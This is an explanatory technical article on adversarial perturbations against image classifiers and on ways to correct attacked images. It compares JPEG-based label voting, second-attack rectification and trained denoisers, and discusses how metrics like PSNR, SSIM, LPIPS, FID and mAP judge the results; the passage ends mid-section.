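# Correcting adversarial images: removing the noise, and judging whether the cleaned image is good enough to use

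## Adversarial images, their correction and the measures of success

An adversarial image is a picture that someone has deliberately altered so that a neural network gives a wrong output. The alteration, called an adversarial perturbation, is a small, computed change that people usually cannot see. In the best-known example, which *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reproduces, a photograph of a panda still looks like a panda after the alteration, but the network's label changes to "gibbon".

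Image correction tries to reverse the damage to an adversarial image, producing a cleaned picture that the network classifies correctly, that looks good, and that people and other programs can use. A method can restore the right label and still leave a poor picture. Researchers usually classify this work as "purification", which means cleaning an input before it reaches a model, often with the help of a generative model (one that has learned to produce realistic images).

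### How an attack computes the perturbation

Most of the research concerns image classifiers, networks that take a picture and return one label from a fixed list. The classifier receives a colour image as a list of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue), each of which starts out as a whole number from 0 to 255. To train a classifier, engineers use a loss function, whose value is lower when the network is more confident in the true label. They compute the gradient of the loss, which lists how fast the loss would change if each of the network's internal weights increased slightly, and adjust the weights to reduce the loss.

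An attacker uses the same machinery the other way round. The weights stay fixed, the gradient is taken over the pixels, and the pixels move so that the loss rises. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, did this in a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here x is the image, y its true label, θ the weights and L the loss. The sign function keeps only the direction of each entry in the gradient, so every pixel value goes up or down by the same small amount ε. An attacker who wants a particular wrong label can instead lower the loss for that label. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) gives this form.

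Surprisingly small changes are enough to fool a network, which Goodfellow and colleagues attribute to the large number of pixels. Suppose that a unit in the network computes a weighted sum of n inputs, with weights of average size m. If every input moves by ε in the direction that increases the sum, the sum rises by εmn. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, so with ε = 8/255 the sum rises by about 4,700 times m, although no single value moves by more than about 3% of its range. Random noise of the same strength mostly cancels out. If all the weights have the same size, it typically moves the sum by only εm√n, or about 12 times m. Even a very simple model can be vulnerable for this reason. A logistic regression that told handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate got 99% wrong after a fast gradient sign attack, though with a much larger ε of 0.25.

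One step is quick but crude. A stronger attack takes many smaller steps of size α, recomputes the gradient after each, and pulls any pixel value that has strayed too far back to the edge of the permitted range. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, use this method, projected gradient descent or PGD, as their main attack:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

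S is the set of permitted perturbations, and Π is the projection that keeps the perturbation within S. For each of several test images, PGD runs from 100,000 random nearby points ended at very similar loss values. This similarity is the basis for the conjecture that no attack relying only on gradients will do much better than PGD.

The ε is the attacker's budget, which limits how much the image may change. Programs normally divide pixel values by 255 so that they run from 0 to 1, so a budget of 8/255 means that no red, green or blue value may change by more than 8 steps on the original 0-to-255 scale. A red value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128. This limit is written ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 8/255, where δ is the perturbation and the ℓ∞ norm is its largest entry in absolute value. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public benchmark for classifiers, uses 8/255 for CIFAR-10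 and CIFAR-100, two sets of 32-by-32-pixel images, and 4/255 for ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. Researchers settled on thresholds this small so that the true label should stay the same. Some tests set an ℓ2 budget instead, which limits the square root of the summed squared changes and so lets an attacker alter a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little.

Real attackers don't have to limit how much they change an image. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, acknowledge that tests with bounded changes match real threats poorly, but defend them because a system that fails against small bounded changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones too.

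### Four responses to an attacked image

An operator can run a detector alongside the classifier and reject any image the detector flags. This prevents a wrong answer, but the operator gets neither a label nor a usable image, and each false alarm discards a good image.

Retraining changes the classifier and leaves the image alone. In adversarial training, engineers attack the network during training and teach it the right answers on the attacked images. Mądry and colleagues write this as a contest between two optimisations:

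$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the attack, which searches for the worst permitted perturbation of each training image. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the perturbed images. This approach requires access to the classifier and the means to retrain it. According to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Liu and Wei, 2025), training against one kind of attack also usually reduces robustness against other kinds.

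The other two responses leave the classifier unchanged. Nguyen, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2022) named them label correction and image correction in *Effects of Image Processing Operations on Adversarial Noise*. Label correction recovers the right class of an adversarial image but doesn't have to produce a clean picture. For example, a self-driving car in front of a tampered stop sign needs only the label "stop sign". Image correction must also produce a picture fit for other uses.

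Correcting the image as well as its label can protect other programs that use the image later. Goodfellow and colleagues recount an earlier finding that classifiers often misclassify the same adversarial image, even when they differ in design or training data. A system that works out the right label but stores or forwards the original image leaves the perturbation in place for the next program, and so does a retrained classifier.

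In Liu and Wei's notation, a purifier f turns the attacked image x into a cleaned one, x̂ = f(x), and a classifier g then labels the result, y = g(x̂). Every purifier of this kind outputs a picture, but tests that check only y can show only label correction. Establishing image correction also requires measuring the quality of x̂ itself.

### Three criteria and what each needs

| Criterion | What a tester needs | Usual scores |
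|---|---|---|
| Label recovery | The true label | Standard and robust accuracy |
| Image quality | The clean original, or a model that scores pictures without one | PSNR, SSIM, LPIPS; FID for whole sets |
| Usability in downstream tasks | A second task with its own correct answers and its own score | Whatever that task uses, such as the share of objects found or words read |

In the laboratory, researchers have all of this because they start from a clean, labelled image and make the attack themselves. Someone who receives a suspicious picture outside the laboratory has neither the original nor its label. In *Image Quality Assessment*, Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004) distinguish full-reference measures, which compare an image with a complete original, from no-reference or "blind" measures, which use no original. For pictures meant for people to view, they regard human judgment as the only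 correct test, but they use formulas because asking people is slow and expensive.

A downstream task is any use of the corrected image, such as finding objects in it, captioning it, reading the text in it, or training another model on it. A score on such a task is hard to interpret alone. If a text-recognition model gets 70% of the words right on corrected images, the errors could come from leftover perturbation, damage from the correction, or small print that was hard to read from the start. Telling these causes apart requires the same model's scores on the clean originals and on the uncorrected attacked images.

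A corrected image can also meet some criteria and fail others. A generative model might replace the dog in a photograph with a slightly different dog of the same breed. The label would be right and the picture attractive, but it would be useless for identifying the original dog.

### Scores for image quality

The peak signal-to-noise ratio, PSNR, is the oldest and simplest of the common scores. *Image Thresholding* (2026) sets it out in two steps. The mean squared error, MSE, takes the difference between a reference image x and a second image y at each of their N pixel values, squares it, and averages the results:

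$$\mathrm{MSE}(x,y) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}(y_k - x_k)^2$$

For a colour image, N counts the red, green and blue values separately. PSNR then compares this error with the largest possible pixel value, L, on a logarithmic scale in decibels (dB), where higher means closer:

$$\mathrm{PSNR}(x,y) = 10\log_{10}\frac{L^2}{\mathrm{MSE}(x,y)}$$

If an attack changes every value in an 8-bit image by exactly 8 steps, the MSE is 64 and the PSNR is 20·log10(255/8), or about 30.1 dB. With changes of 4 steps, the PSNR is about 36.1 dB. These are the lowest PSNRs possible when changes are limited to 8 and 4 steps, since changing any value by less raises the PSNR. *Fast Cosine Transform to increase speed-up and efficiency of Karhunen-Loeve Transform* (2016) gives 30 to 50 dB as the typical range for lossy image compression, the kind used on everyday photographs.

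An attacked image can score well on quality and still be misclassified. Nguyen and colleagues measured a collection of attacked images that the target classifiers all got wrong, and found an average PSNR of about 40 dB, which corresponds to a typical change of two or three steps per value. A PSNR of, say, 32 dB for a corrected image is therefore hard to interpret without the attacked image's score before correction. Against an 8/255 attack, leaving the image unchanged guarantees at least 30.1 dB.

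PSNR counts every deviation equally, regardless of its position or the pixels around it, so it matches human vision poorly. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, give the example of blur, which looks bad but adds little squared error. Liu and Wei mention the reverse case, in which a picture shifted sideways by one pixel looks identical but can differ greatly from the original when compared pixel by pixel.

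Wang and colleagues designed the structural similarity index, SSIM, to do better. It compares two images A and B through a small window that slides across both. In each position it takes the local means μ (brightness), the variances σ² (contrast) and the covariance σ_AB (whether light and dark fall in the same places), and combines them. In the form that *Understanding SSIM* (2020) gives:

$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_A\mu_B + C_1)(2\sigma_{AB}+C_2)}{(\mu_A^2+\mu_B^2+C_1)(\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C_2)}$$

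The window is 11 by 11 pixels, with more weight on pixels near the centre. The constants C₁ = (0.01L)² and C₂ = (0.03L)² prevent division by zero. The image's score is the average over all window positions, and a score of 1 means the two images are identical.

SSIM behaves quite differently from PSNR on adversarial noise. If noise of plus or minus 8 steps that averages to zero is added to a flat grey patch, the means agree, the covariance is zero, and SSIM falls to about 0.48. On a busy patch whose values already vary with a standard deviation of 50, the same noise leaves SSIM at about 0.99. PSNR is 30.1 dB in both cases. Likewise, grain in a photograph shows in a clear sky and disappears in foliage. Wang and colleagues make a similar point with a photograph of a boat, which they distorted in five ways, each with an MSE of 210 (a PSNR of 24.9 dB). SSIM ranged from 0.69 for heavy JPEG compression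 to 0.99 for a uniform shift in brightness.

*Understanding SSIM* criticises the index on many grounds, several of which matter for correction. People often convert colour images to grey before computing SSIM, so two clearly different colours of equal brightness can score around 0.99. The index is also too sensitive near black. A black image and one that is 2 steps brighter look the same but score about 0.62, while the same difference near white scores almost exactly 1. The paper also cites earlier work which found that, with the constants set to zero, SSIM very closely follows a local version of the squared error. A study that reports both PSNR and SSIM therefore doesn't provide two fully independent pieces of evidence.

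LPIPS, the learned perceptual distance of Zhang and colleagues, passes both images through a neural network trained for another purpose, typically classification, and measures how far apart the resulting internal activations are. A lower score means the images are more similar. To calibrate the distance, they collected 484,000 human judgments, mostly about which of two distorted patches looked more like the original. Such distances agreed with people far better than PSNR or SSIM did. But the patches were only 64 by 64 pixels, a size chosen to bring out low-level similarity, so LPIPS may be a weak guide to whether a face still looks like the same person.

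LPIPS is a neural network, and it can be attacked too. *R-LPIPS* (2023) reports that changes of at most 0.05 per pixel value, nearly imperceptible to people, pushed the LPIPS distance above 0.5 for nearly all of its test images. *E-LPIPS* (2019) shows the opposite failure, in which an attack changes an image greatly but its LPIPS distance from the source stays the same. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) finds that imperceptible changes often reverse a metric's ranking of which of two images is closer to a reference. These attacks targeted the metrics, and a perturbation aimed at a classifier need not have the same effect. But a bad LPIPS score on an attacked image may partly reflect the perturbation's effect on LPIPS's own features rather than how the image looks.

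The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares two sets of images. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) proposed it for judging generative models. To calculate it, one runs both sets through the Inception network, summarises each set's features by their mean and covariance, and computes the distance between the two bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions with those values. A lower FID means the sets are more similar. FID doesn't compare each corrected image with its own original, so a corrector that returned the right images for the wrong inputs could still get a perfect score.

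*Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them* (Chong and Forsyth, 2019) shows that FID is also biased when estimated from a finite sample. The size of the bias depends on the model under test, so one model can score better than another only because its bias is smaller, even when both are tested on the same number of images. *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for Gaussian data, the bias of the usual estimate shrinks only in inverse proportion to the number of images and grows with the square of the number of features. The standard sample is 50,000 images, and small differences in FID on a much smaller test set deserve little trust.

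When no original exists, a tester can use a no-reference quality metric, a model that scores the corrected image alone. The tester can use this score to distinguish a clean-looking image from a noisy one, but not to detect whether the corrector has changed what the image shows.

### Accuracy and the attacker's knowledge

Two figures measure label recovery. Standard accuracy is the share of unattacked images that the classifier labels correctly with the correction in place. The operator seldom knows which images have been attacked, so clean images also pass through the corrector, which may degrade them. Robust accuracy is the share that the classifier still labels correctly under a stated attack. In its strict form, an image counts only if g(f(x + δ)) = y for every perturbation δ within the budget, where f is the corrector, g is the classifier and y is the correct label.

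Croce and colleagues note that calculating exactly how many images withstand every perturbation is intractable in general, so testers run an attack and count the images that survive. This count is an upper bound, because a stronger attack might break more images, and a weak attack makes any method look good. The benchmark by Croce and colleagues, the most standardised test in the field, runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images that withstood the previous ones. It excludes systems that have zero gradients, act randomly, or run an optimisation for each input, because these features often hinder the standard attacks without making the system much more robust. Many image correctors have at least one of these features and are therefore excluded. JPEG compression rounds its numbers, which makes the gradients zero, and a diffusion model, which cleans an image by removing random noise step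 by step, normally draws fresh noise each time.

To interpret a robust accuracy, readers also need to know what the attacker knew. An attacker who knows nothing about the system can build a perturbation against another classifier and hope that it also works on this one. An attacker who knows only the classifier can use its gradients to build the perturbation, but does not account for the correction. An attacker who knows both can mount an adaptive attack, which uses knowledge of the correction method to look for a perturbation that survives it.

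The usual terms blur these levels. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) defines "white-box" as complete access to the model and its defences, with grey-box, black-box and no-box below it. Yet a paper may call its test white-box when the attacker knew every weight of the classifier but did not know the corrector existed. Papers on detection call the same attacker "zero-knowledge". *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) uses the term for someone who attacks the unprotected classifier, unaware that a detector is in place.

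Carlini and colleagues call that test an "absolute bare-minimum". They hold that a defender must assume the method is public, as cryptographers do, and may keep secret only things that are easy to replace, such as random numbers drawn afresh for each image. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) applies the same rule, and so does not accept a fixed perturbation tried against a fixed defence as evidence of robustness to an attacker who knows the defence. This seems right for claims about security. For an archivist cleaning old files, however, the weaker test measures roughly what matters, because the attacker can no longer adapt those images to the defence. It is not enough if the attacker can submit new images and see the results.

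## Correction by JPEG compression with a quality setting chosen for each image

Nguyen and colleagues designed their corrector for a situation much like the archivist's. They considered only classical attacks, which are not built to survive image processing. These attacks need little computation, so someone could produce adversarial images in bulk, for instance to contaminate a network's training data. Nguyen's team proposes cleaning such data as one use for the corrector. Their three conditions for a corrector match the criteria of label recovery, image quality and usability, and they also want it to preserve the quality and usability of normal images. Their method uses JPEG compression and chooses its strength separately for each image.

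### The test images

Nguyen and colleagues took four networks already trained on ImageNet (VGG-16, VGG-19, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50). For each network, they randomly picked 1,000 photographs that it classified correctly, which gave 4,000 normal images. They ran 12 attacks on every photograph. Five were targeted attacks, meant to make the network assign a probability of 99% to one particular wrong label. They chose the label 100 places further along ImageNet's list because the list tends to put similar things close together (239 is a Bernese mountain dog and 245 a French bulldog). The other seven attacks only had to push the network's original first guess out of its top five.

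They saved each result as a JPEG file at the highest quality, loaded it again, and kept it only if the network still got it wrong. This left 22,326 adversarial images from 48,000 attempts. An iterated gradient attack using ℓ2 distance produced 2,871 of them, while ADef, which bends the picture slightly, produced only seven.

An answer counted as correct if the true label was among the network's five most probable labels. This top-five scoring is common for ImageNet but lenient, because an image can count as corrected even when the attacker's label still comes first. Because of how the images were selected, accuracy before correction was 100% on normal images and 0% on adversarial ones, so correction could only lower the first figure and raise the second.

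### Why ordinary image processing disturbs an attack

A JPEG encoder cuts the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and rewrites each block as a mixture of 64 wave patterns, from a flat tone to a fine checkerboard. It divides the strength of each pattern by a step size and rounds the result to a whole number. Lowering the quality setting makes the steps larger. The steps are generally larger for fine patterns, which people hardly notice.

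Suppose the rounding step for one fine pattern is 40, and an attack raises the pattern's strength from 83 to 89. Both values round to two steps and come back as 80, so the attack's change disappears. But if the attack raises the strength from 98 to 104, it crosses the rounding boundary at 100, and the value comes back as 120 instead of 80. Rounding therefore removes most small changes and enlarges a few. At quality 100, the steps are so small that rounding removes almost nothing, which is why most of the attacked images still worked as attacks after being saved as JPEG files.

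*The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples* (2018) identifies this suppression of fine detail as the main reason compression helps. *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy, 2016) suggests a related explanation. Image collections such as ImageNet consist of JPEG files, so networks learn from pictures with the regularities of that format. An attack probably moves a picture away from those regularities, and compressing it again may move it back.

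To test whether any noise of similar size would work as well, Dziugaite and colleagues took the changes that JPEG made to each attacked image, shuffled them among the pixels, and added them to the image. The images stayed adversarial, and the network's average confidence in its original label fell even lower. The benefit therefore depends on where JPEG makes its changes, not only on their size. It also depends on the attack's strength. A one-step attack that moved each value by 1 on the 0-to-255 scale cut the average probability of the original label from about 0.6 to below 0.15, and compression at quality 75 brought it back to just over 0.4. Compression hardly helped against changes of 5 or 10 on the same scale. Dziugaite and colleagues concluded that they did not yet understand why it worked on small changes.

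Nguyen and colleagues scaled and rotated images using nearest-neighbour interpolation, which drops, repeats or moves pixels without averaging them. A dog's outlines easily survive this, but a perturbation is more easily disrupted because its positive and negative changes have to line up with the network's weights. Blurring averages neighbouring pixels, so these changes partly cancel, but it also softens the edges the network relies on. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) printed adversarial images and photographed the prints with a phone. They expected uncontrolled lighting and camera angles to disrupt perturbations that depend on exact pixel values, yet a large fraction of the images still fooled the network.

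Nguyen and colleagues tried 38 settings: 16 JPEG qualities from 100 to 25, ten scales from 75% to 125%, four sizes of blur, and rotations of one to eight degrees. The table gives some of their results for ResNet-50, with counts summed over the 12 attacks.

| Operation | Normal images now wrong | Adversarial images still wrong |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 100 | 0.1% | 98% |
| JPEG, quality 80 | 1.8% | 13% |
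| JPEG, quality 60 | 3.3% | 12% |
| JPEG, quality 20 | 9.2% | 20% |
| Scaling to 85% | 2.3% | 10% |
| Blur, 3 by 3 pixels | 25.9% | 16% |
| Rotation by 2 degrees | 3.2% | 18% |

Compressing to quality 80 gives most of the benefit of JPEG, and very strong compression makes both columns worse. These figures are averages, and results differ widely between attacks. At quality 80, 34% of the images from the fast gradient sign method still fooled the network, compared with 11% for its iterated version and 5% for DeepFool, an attack that searches for the smallest change that works. The fast gradient sign method, which takes only one step, is the hardest of the three to correct, probably because it makes larger changes than it needs to.

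### The label vote

No single setting suits every image, so Nguyen and colleagues recover the label by a vote. They make many processed copies of the image, take the network's five most probable labels for each copy, and count how often each label appears. The five most frequent labels become the corrected top five. The vote requires no training or changes to the network.

Nguyen, Kuribayashi and colleagues had published the vote, with the same results, in *Detecting and Correcting Adversarial Images Using Image Processing Operations* (2019), before they added image correction. JPEG copies alone corrected 88.63% of the adversarial images and kept 96.30% of the normal ones correct. Scaled copies alone corrected fewer adversarial images (85.69%) but kept more normal ones correct (97.82%). Using both kinds gave the best results, correcting 89.91% of the adversarial images and keeping 98.12%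 of the normal ones correct. Combining several compressed versions of an image was not entirely new, since *Keeping the Bad Guys Out* (2017) had already used ensembles based on JPEG compression against attacks.

The main drawback is computation, because the network has to classify 26 pictures (16 JPEG copies and ten scaled ones) to label one. An operator can avoid much of this work by running a detector first and voting only on the images it flags. The vote also limits the damage from false alarms, because it would still return the right label for about 98% of the normal images flagged by mistake.

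### From the label to a corrected picture

The vote produces labels, and none of the 26 copies is yet "the" corrected image. The simplest way to get one is to compress every image at the same fixed quality. Nguyen and colleagues instead use the vote to choose a quality for each image:

1. They run the label vote to obtain five corrected labels.
2. For each of these labels, they go down the list of qualities (100, 95, 90 and so on to 40) and note the highest one at which the network returns that label.
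3. They choose one of the noted qualities and compress the image with it.

In this made-up example, an attacker has altered a photograph of a tabby cat so that the network labels it "toaster". The vote gives the five labels below. A quality setting "returns" a label if that label is among the network's top five for the image compressed at that setting.

| Label from the vote | Highest quality that returns it |
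|---|---|
| Toaster | 100 |
| Tiger cat | 95 |
| Egyptian cat | 90 |
| Lynx | 85 |
| Tabby cat | 75 |

Nguyen and colleagues compared four rules for the third step: take the maximum, the median, the second-lowest or the minimum. The maximum here is 100, which leaves the picture almost unchanged and the attack intact. The median (90) and the second-lowest (85) also fail because "tabby cat" first returns at 75, so only the minimum works. On an unattacked photograph, the network will usually return all five labels at quality 100, so every rule selects 100 and the picture loses almost nothing.

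The minimum rule can compress an image more than necessary. If "tabby cat" had returned at quality 95 and "lynx" only at 75, the rule would still have compressed the image at 75, because the procedure doesn't identify which of the five labels is the true one. The rule can also fail, because a label that returns at 85 may drop out again at 75.

| Method | Normal images correct | Adversarial images correct |
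|---|---|---|
| Fixed quality 90 | 98.40% | 77.38% |
| Fixed quality 80 | 97.17% | 86.24% |
| Fixed quality 60 | 94.97% | 88.46% |
| Fixed quality 40 | 93.12% | 87.28% |
| Maximum rule | 99.65% | 25.81% |
| Median rule | 99.55% | 54.03% |
| Second-lowest rule | 98.98% | 72.96% |
| Minimum rule | 97.52% | 88.98% |
| Denoising autoencoder | 57.77% | 49.81% |

The minimum rule corrects slightly more adversarial images than the best fixed quality, 60, and keeps about 2.5 percentage points more of the normal ones. Compared with a fixed quality of 80, it gains 0.35 points on normal images and 2.7 on adversarial ones, which is a small improvement given the added complexity. Its results are within one point of the label vote's on both kinds of image, so producing an image as well as a label reduces accuracy only slightly.

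The denoising autoencoder, a network trained to rebuild clean images from copies with random noise added, did badly even on normal images. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that its output is statistically unlike ordinary photographs, so the classifiers fail on it.

Whether to apply the minimum rule to every image depends on how many are adversarial. The rule removes the correct label from about 2.5 of every 100 normal images and restores it to about 89 of every 100 adversarial ones. At these rates, if fewer than about 3% of the images are adversarial, correcting every image loses more correct labels than it gains. An operator might still accept that loss, because an error an attacker chose can do more harm than an accidental one.

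The stronger argument for choosing the quality per image is that it preserves the picture better. Nguyen and colleagues compared the corrected adversarial images with their clean originals and found that the minimum rule gave a higher average PSNR and SSIM than a fixed quality. The difference arises because few images underwent the heavy compression that a fixed quality of 60 imposes on all of them. A histogram of the chosen settings shows that the rule selected quality 100 for most normal images and between 75 and 95 for more than two-thirds of the adversarial ones. A minority of adversarial images still scored poorly on both measures after correction. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to extreme cases in the dataset, whose quality the algorithm could not fully recover.

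These results come from faint perturbations and four convolutional networks (networks that scan an image with small filters), and there is reason to expect worse results with stronger perturbations or other kinds of network. In *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models*, Räber, Plesner and colleagues (2025) tested fixed JPEG qualities on ten easy ImageNet classes, against an iterated attack that did not account for the compression. At quality 25 and a perturbation budget of 8/255, a ResNet-50 still classified 98% of the images correctly, but a vision transformer, which has a different design, classified only 56% correctly. For the transformer, stronger attacks required lower qualities. This supports adapting the quality to each image, but also suggests that a list of qualities that stops at 40 may not go low enough.

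### Whether the corrected pictures are usable

Nguyen and colleagues made usability one of their three conditions but did not test the corrected images on a second task. Their evidence is classification results, PSNR, SSIM and some sample pictures in which the original, attacked and corrected versions look much alike. The classification results are also less independent than they appear, because the algorithm uses the network to choose the quality setting. A setting that removes enough of the perturbation for one network may not remove enough for another.

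Work on unattacked images gives some idea of how JPEG affects other tasks. In *A Perspective on Deep Vision Performance with Standard Image and Video Codecs*, Reich, Hahn and colleagues (2024) compressed images at many qualities and compared each model's output with its output on the uncompressed image. Classification stayed fairly stable down to a quality of about 30. Object detection suffered even under weak compression. Semantic segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel, stayed largely stable only above 90. In one street scene, a segmentation model labelled parts of a pavement and a pole as a fence at quality 60. At 20 it mislabelled large areas, including the road, although the picture still looked much like the original. Reich and colleagues infer that JPEG preserves the overall content of an image but damages local detail.

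The minimum rule mostly selects qualities between 75 and 95 for adversarial images, and segmentation begins to degrade within that range. A corrected street photograph could therefore get the right label and still be a poor input for a program that has to find the edge of the road. Only a segmentation test on the corrected images would show how large the loss is.

PSNR and SSIM cannot replace that test. In *Benchmarking and Enhancing VLM for Compressed Image Understanding*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured how well models answer questions about compressed images, and found that images with high pixel-level scores did not always get good answers. PSNR tracked performance more closely on reading text than on most of the broader tasks. Most of their images were more heavily compressed than the minimum rule's output, but light compression can matter too. In *Visually Prompted Benchmarks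 Are Surprisingly Fragile* (2025), changes of JPEG quality between 70 and 90, which people can barely see, changed the ranking of models on some visual tasks.

*DRIFT* (2026) comes closer to the missing experiment, although its attack is a conspicuous patch aimed at robot-control models. It reports how often simulated robots completed their tasks at five JPEG qualities, with and without the patch. Without the patch, success rates stayed between 71% and 100% at all five qualities, so compression alone did not break the robots' control. At quality 50, the patch reduced the success rate by only 2% relative to the unattacked rate. The reduction rose to 28.7% when the attack took the compression into account.

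Nguyen and colleagues also left out attacks built to survive image transformations, which they named as a challenge for future work. Fixed JPEG compression does far worse against an attacker who plans for it. In *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025), accuracy on ImageNet at 8/255 was 60.76% when the attacker ignored the compression and 0.24% under the strongest attack that allowed for it.

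### Recovering the label by a second attack

Morimoto, Morita and Ono (2026), in *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities*, recover the original label by attacking the adversarial image again, without trying to clean it. Many attacks look for the smallest change that works, so they leave the image just inside the region of the wrong label. A small push away from that label should then move it back across the boundary. In the simplest version, the defender applies the fast gradient sign method to the adversarial image to raise the loss for the wrong label the network currently gives it, which lowers the network's confidence in that label. The defender increases ε in small steps until the label changes, and takes the new label as the original one. The reasoning is exact only under the strong assumptions that the image is very close to the boundary, that only the wrong label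 and the true one are in contention, and that the network behaves almost linearly nearby.

This simple version recovered between 92.6% and 99.9% of the labels against seven untargeted attacks on ImageNet. These rates are higher than the label vote's, but the experiments used different attacks, networks and scoring, so we cannot tell from them which method is better.

However, the image still contains almost all of the adversarial perturbation after its label is corrected. For an iterated gradient attack on ImageNet, the original perturbation had an average ℓ2 size of 0.235, while a second attack of the same type changed the image by only 0.001. Even if that change were exactly opposite to the perturbation, it would remove less than half a percent of it. Against LocalSearch, which alters a few pixels strongly and uses no gradients, the second attack recovered about 98% of the labels but removed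 practically none of the perturbation, because its change was almost at right angles to the original one.

The method also recovers fewer true labels when an attack moves the image far from the true label's region. Morimoto and colleagues tested targeted attacks aimed at the labels that the network ranked second to fifth. For a one-step attack on ImageNet, the method recovered 91.7% of the true labels when the target was the second-ranked label, but only 15.6% when it was the fifth. An iterated attack aimed at the fifth left a much smaller perturbation, and the method still recovered 89.1%. JPEG compression, by contrast, corrected more of the targeted images than the non-targeted ones in a test on ResNet-50. At quality 80, it left 9% of the targeted images from Nguyen and colleagues misclassified, compared with 17% of the non-targeted ones, even though the targeted attacks aimed at distant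 labels with 99% confidence. The vote and the second attack may therefore fail on different images.

Morimoto and colleagues also compared their method with a vote over 25 copies of each image, all with random noise of one fixed strength. At the same strength, the vote recovered about 90% of the labels on ImageNet for the five gradient-based attacks but only about 15% on the much smaller CIFAR-10 images. The vote by Nguyen and colleagues covers a range of strengths, so it should depend less on choosing one strength well, although neither group tested this.

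A second attack cannot be used on clean images, because it continues until the label changes and so makes a correct label wrong. A detector must therefore select the adversarial images first, and clean images that it flags by mistake end up mislabelled. With one detector on ImageNet, the combined system correctly labelled 98.2% of adversarial images but only 87.6% of clean ones.

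## A trained purifier tested on classification, segmentation and object detection

In *A Self-supervised Approach for Adversarial Robustness*, published two years before Nguyen and colleagues' corrector, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2020) trained one network to clean attacked images. They then tested it, unchanged, in front of a classifier and in front of a network that finds and outlines objects.

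### What location-sensitive tasks require

A classifier can label an image largely without locating the objects in it. Many classifiers average their final features over the whole image before assigning a label, so a dog on the left counts the same as a dog on the right. An object detector labels each object and draws a box around it. Semantic segmentation gives every pixel a class, and instance segmentation outlines each object separately. An image corrected for detection or segmentation must keep its edges in place and preserve small and distant objects. It must also be clean everywhere, because leftover perturbation in one corner can hide an object there or produce a false one.

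The scores for these tasks rest on intersection over union (IoU), which compares a predicted region A with the true region B:

$$\mathrm{IoU}(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Intersection over union (IoU) is the area two regions share divided by the area they cover together. For semantic segmentation, testers compute the IoU for each class by comparing the pixels the model assigned to that class with the pixels that belong to it. The average over all classes is the mean IoU, or mIoU.

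Object detection is scored with mean average precision (mAP). A detector returns a list of boxes, each with a label and a confidence. A box is correct if its label is right and its IoU with a true box reaches a threshold, often 0.5. A second box on the same object counts as an error. The tester goes through the boxes from most to least confident, tracking precision (the share of boxes so far that are correct) and recall (the share of true objects found so far). Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and mAP is its mean over all classes. mAP@50 and mAP@75 use IoU thresholds of 0.5 and 0.75, while the main score for COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes, averages over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. Instance segmentation can use the same score, with outlines in place of boxes.

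Suppose a detector draws a box of the right size around a car 100 pixels wide, but 20 pixels too far to the right. The IoU is 80/120, or 0.67, so the box counts as correct at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.75. A corrector that blurs the car's edges can cause an error like this without changing the label "car".

### Why matching the pixels is not enough

A corrector can be trained on attacked images by penalising each pixel of its output for differing from the clean original. Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017) tried this first in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* and found that it could fail badly. They trained two denoisers on 210,000 attacked ImageNet images: an autoencoder, which squeezes the picture through a narrow middle layer, and a U-Net, which has extra connections that carry fine detail past the middle. The U-Net predicts the perturbation,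 which is then subtracted from the image.

The table shows their results for the Inception v3 classifier at a budget of 16/255. The attacker knew the classifier but not the denoiser. Liao and colleagues called this "white-box" but acknowledged in a footnote that "oblivious" was the proper term.

| Correction | Pixel difference from the original | Attacked images correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0437 | 14.4% |
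| Autoencoder, pixel loss | 0.0360 | 36.7% |
| U-Net, pixel loss | 0.0164 | 13.8% |

The U-Net removed 62% of the pixel difference, but the classifier was slightly less accurate than with no correction. The autoencoder left more than twice as much pixel difference as the U-Net, but the classifier labeled far more of its outputs correctly. However, the autoencoder also reduced accuracy on clean images from 76.7% to 58.3%.

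To find the cause, Liao and colleagues followed the leftover error through the classifier. At each layer l they compared the features f_l of the denoised image x̂ with those of the clean image x:

$$E_l = \frac{\lVert f_l(\hat{x}) - f_l(x) \rVert}{\lVert f_l(x) \rVert}$$

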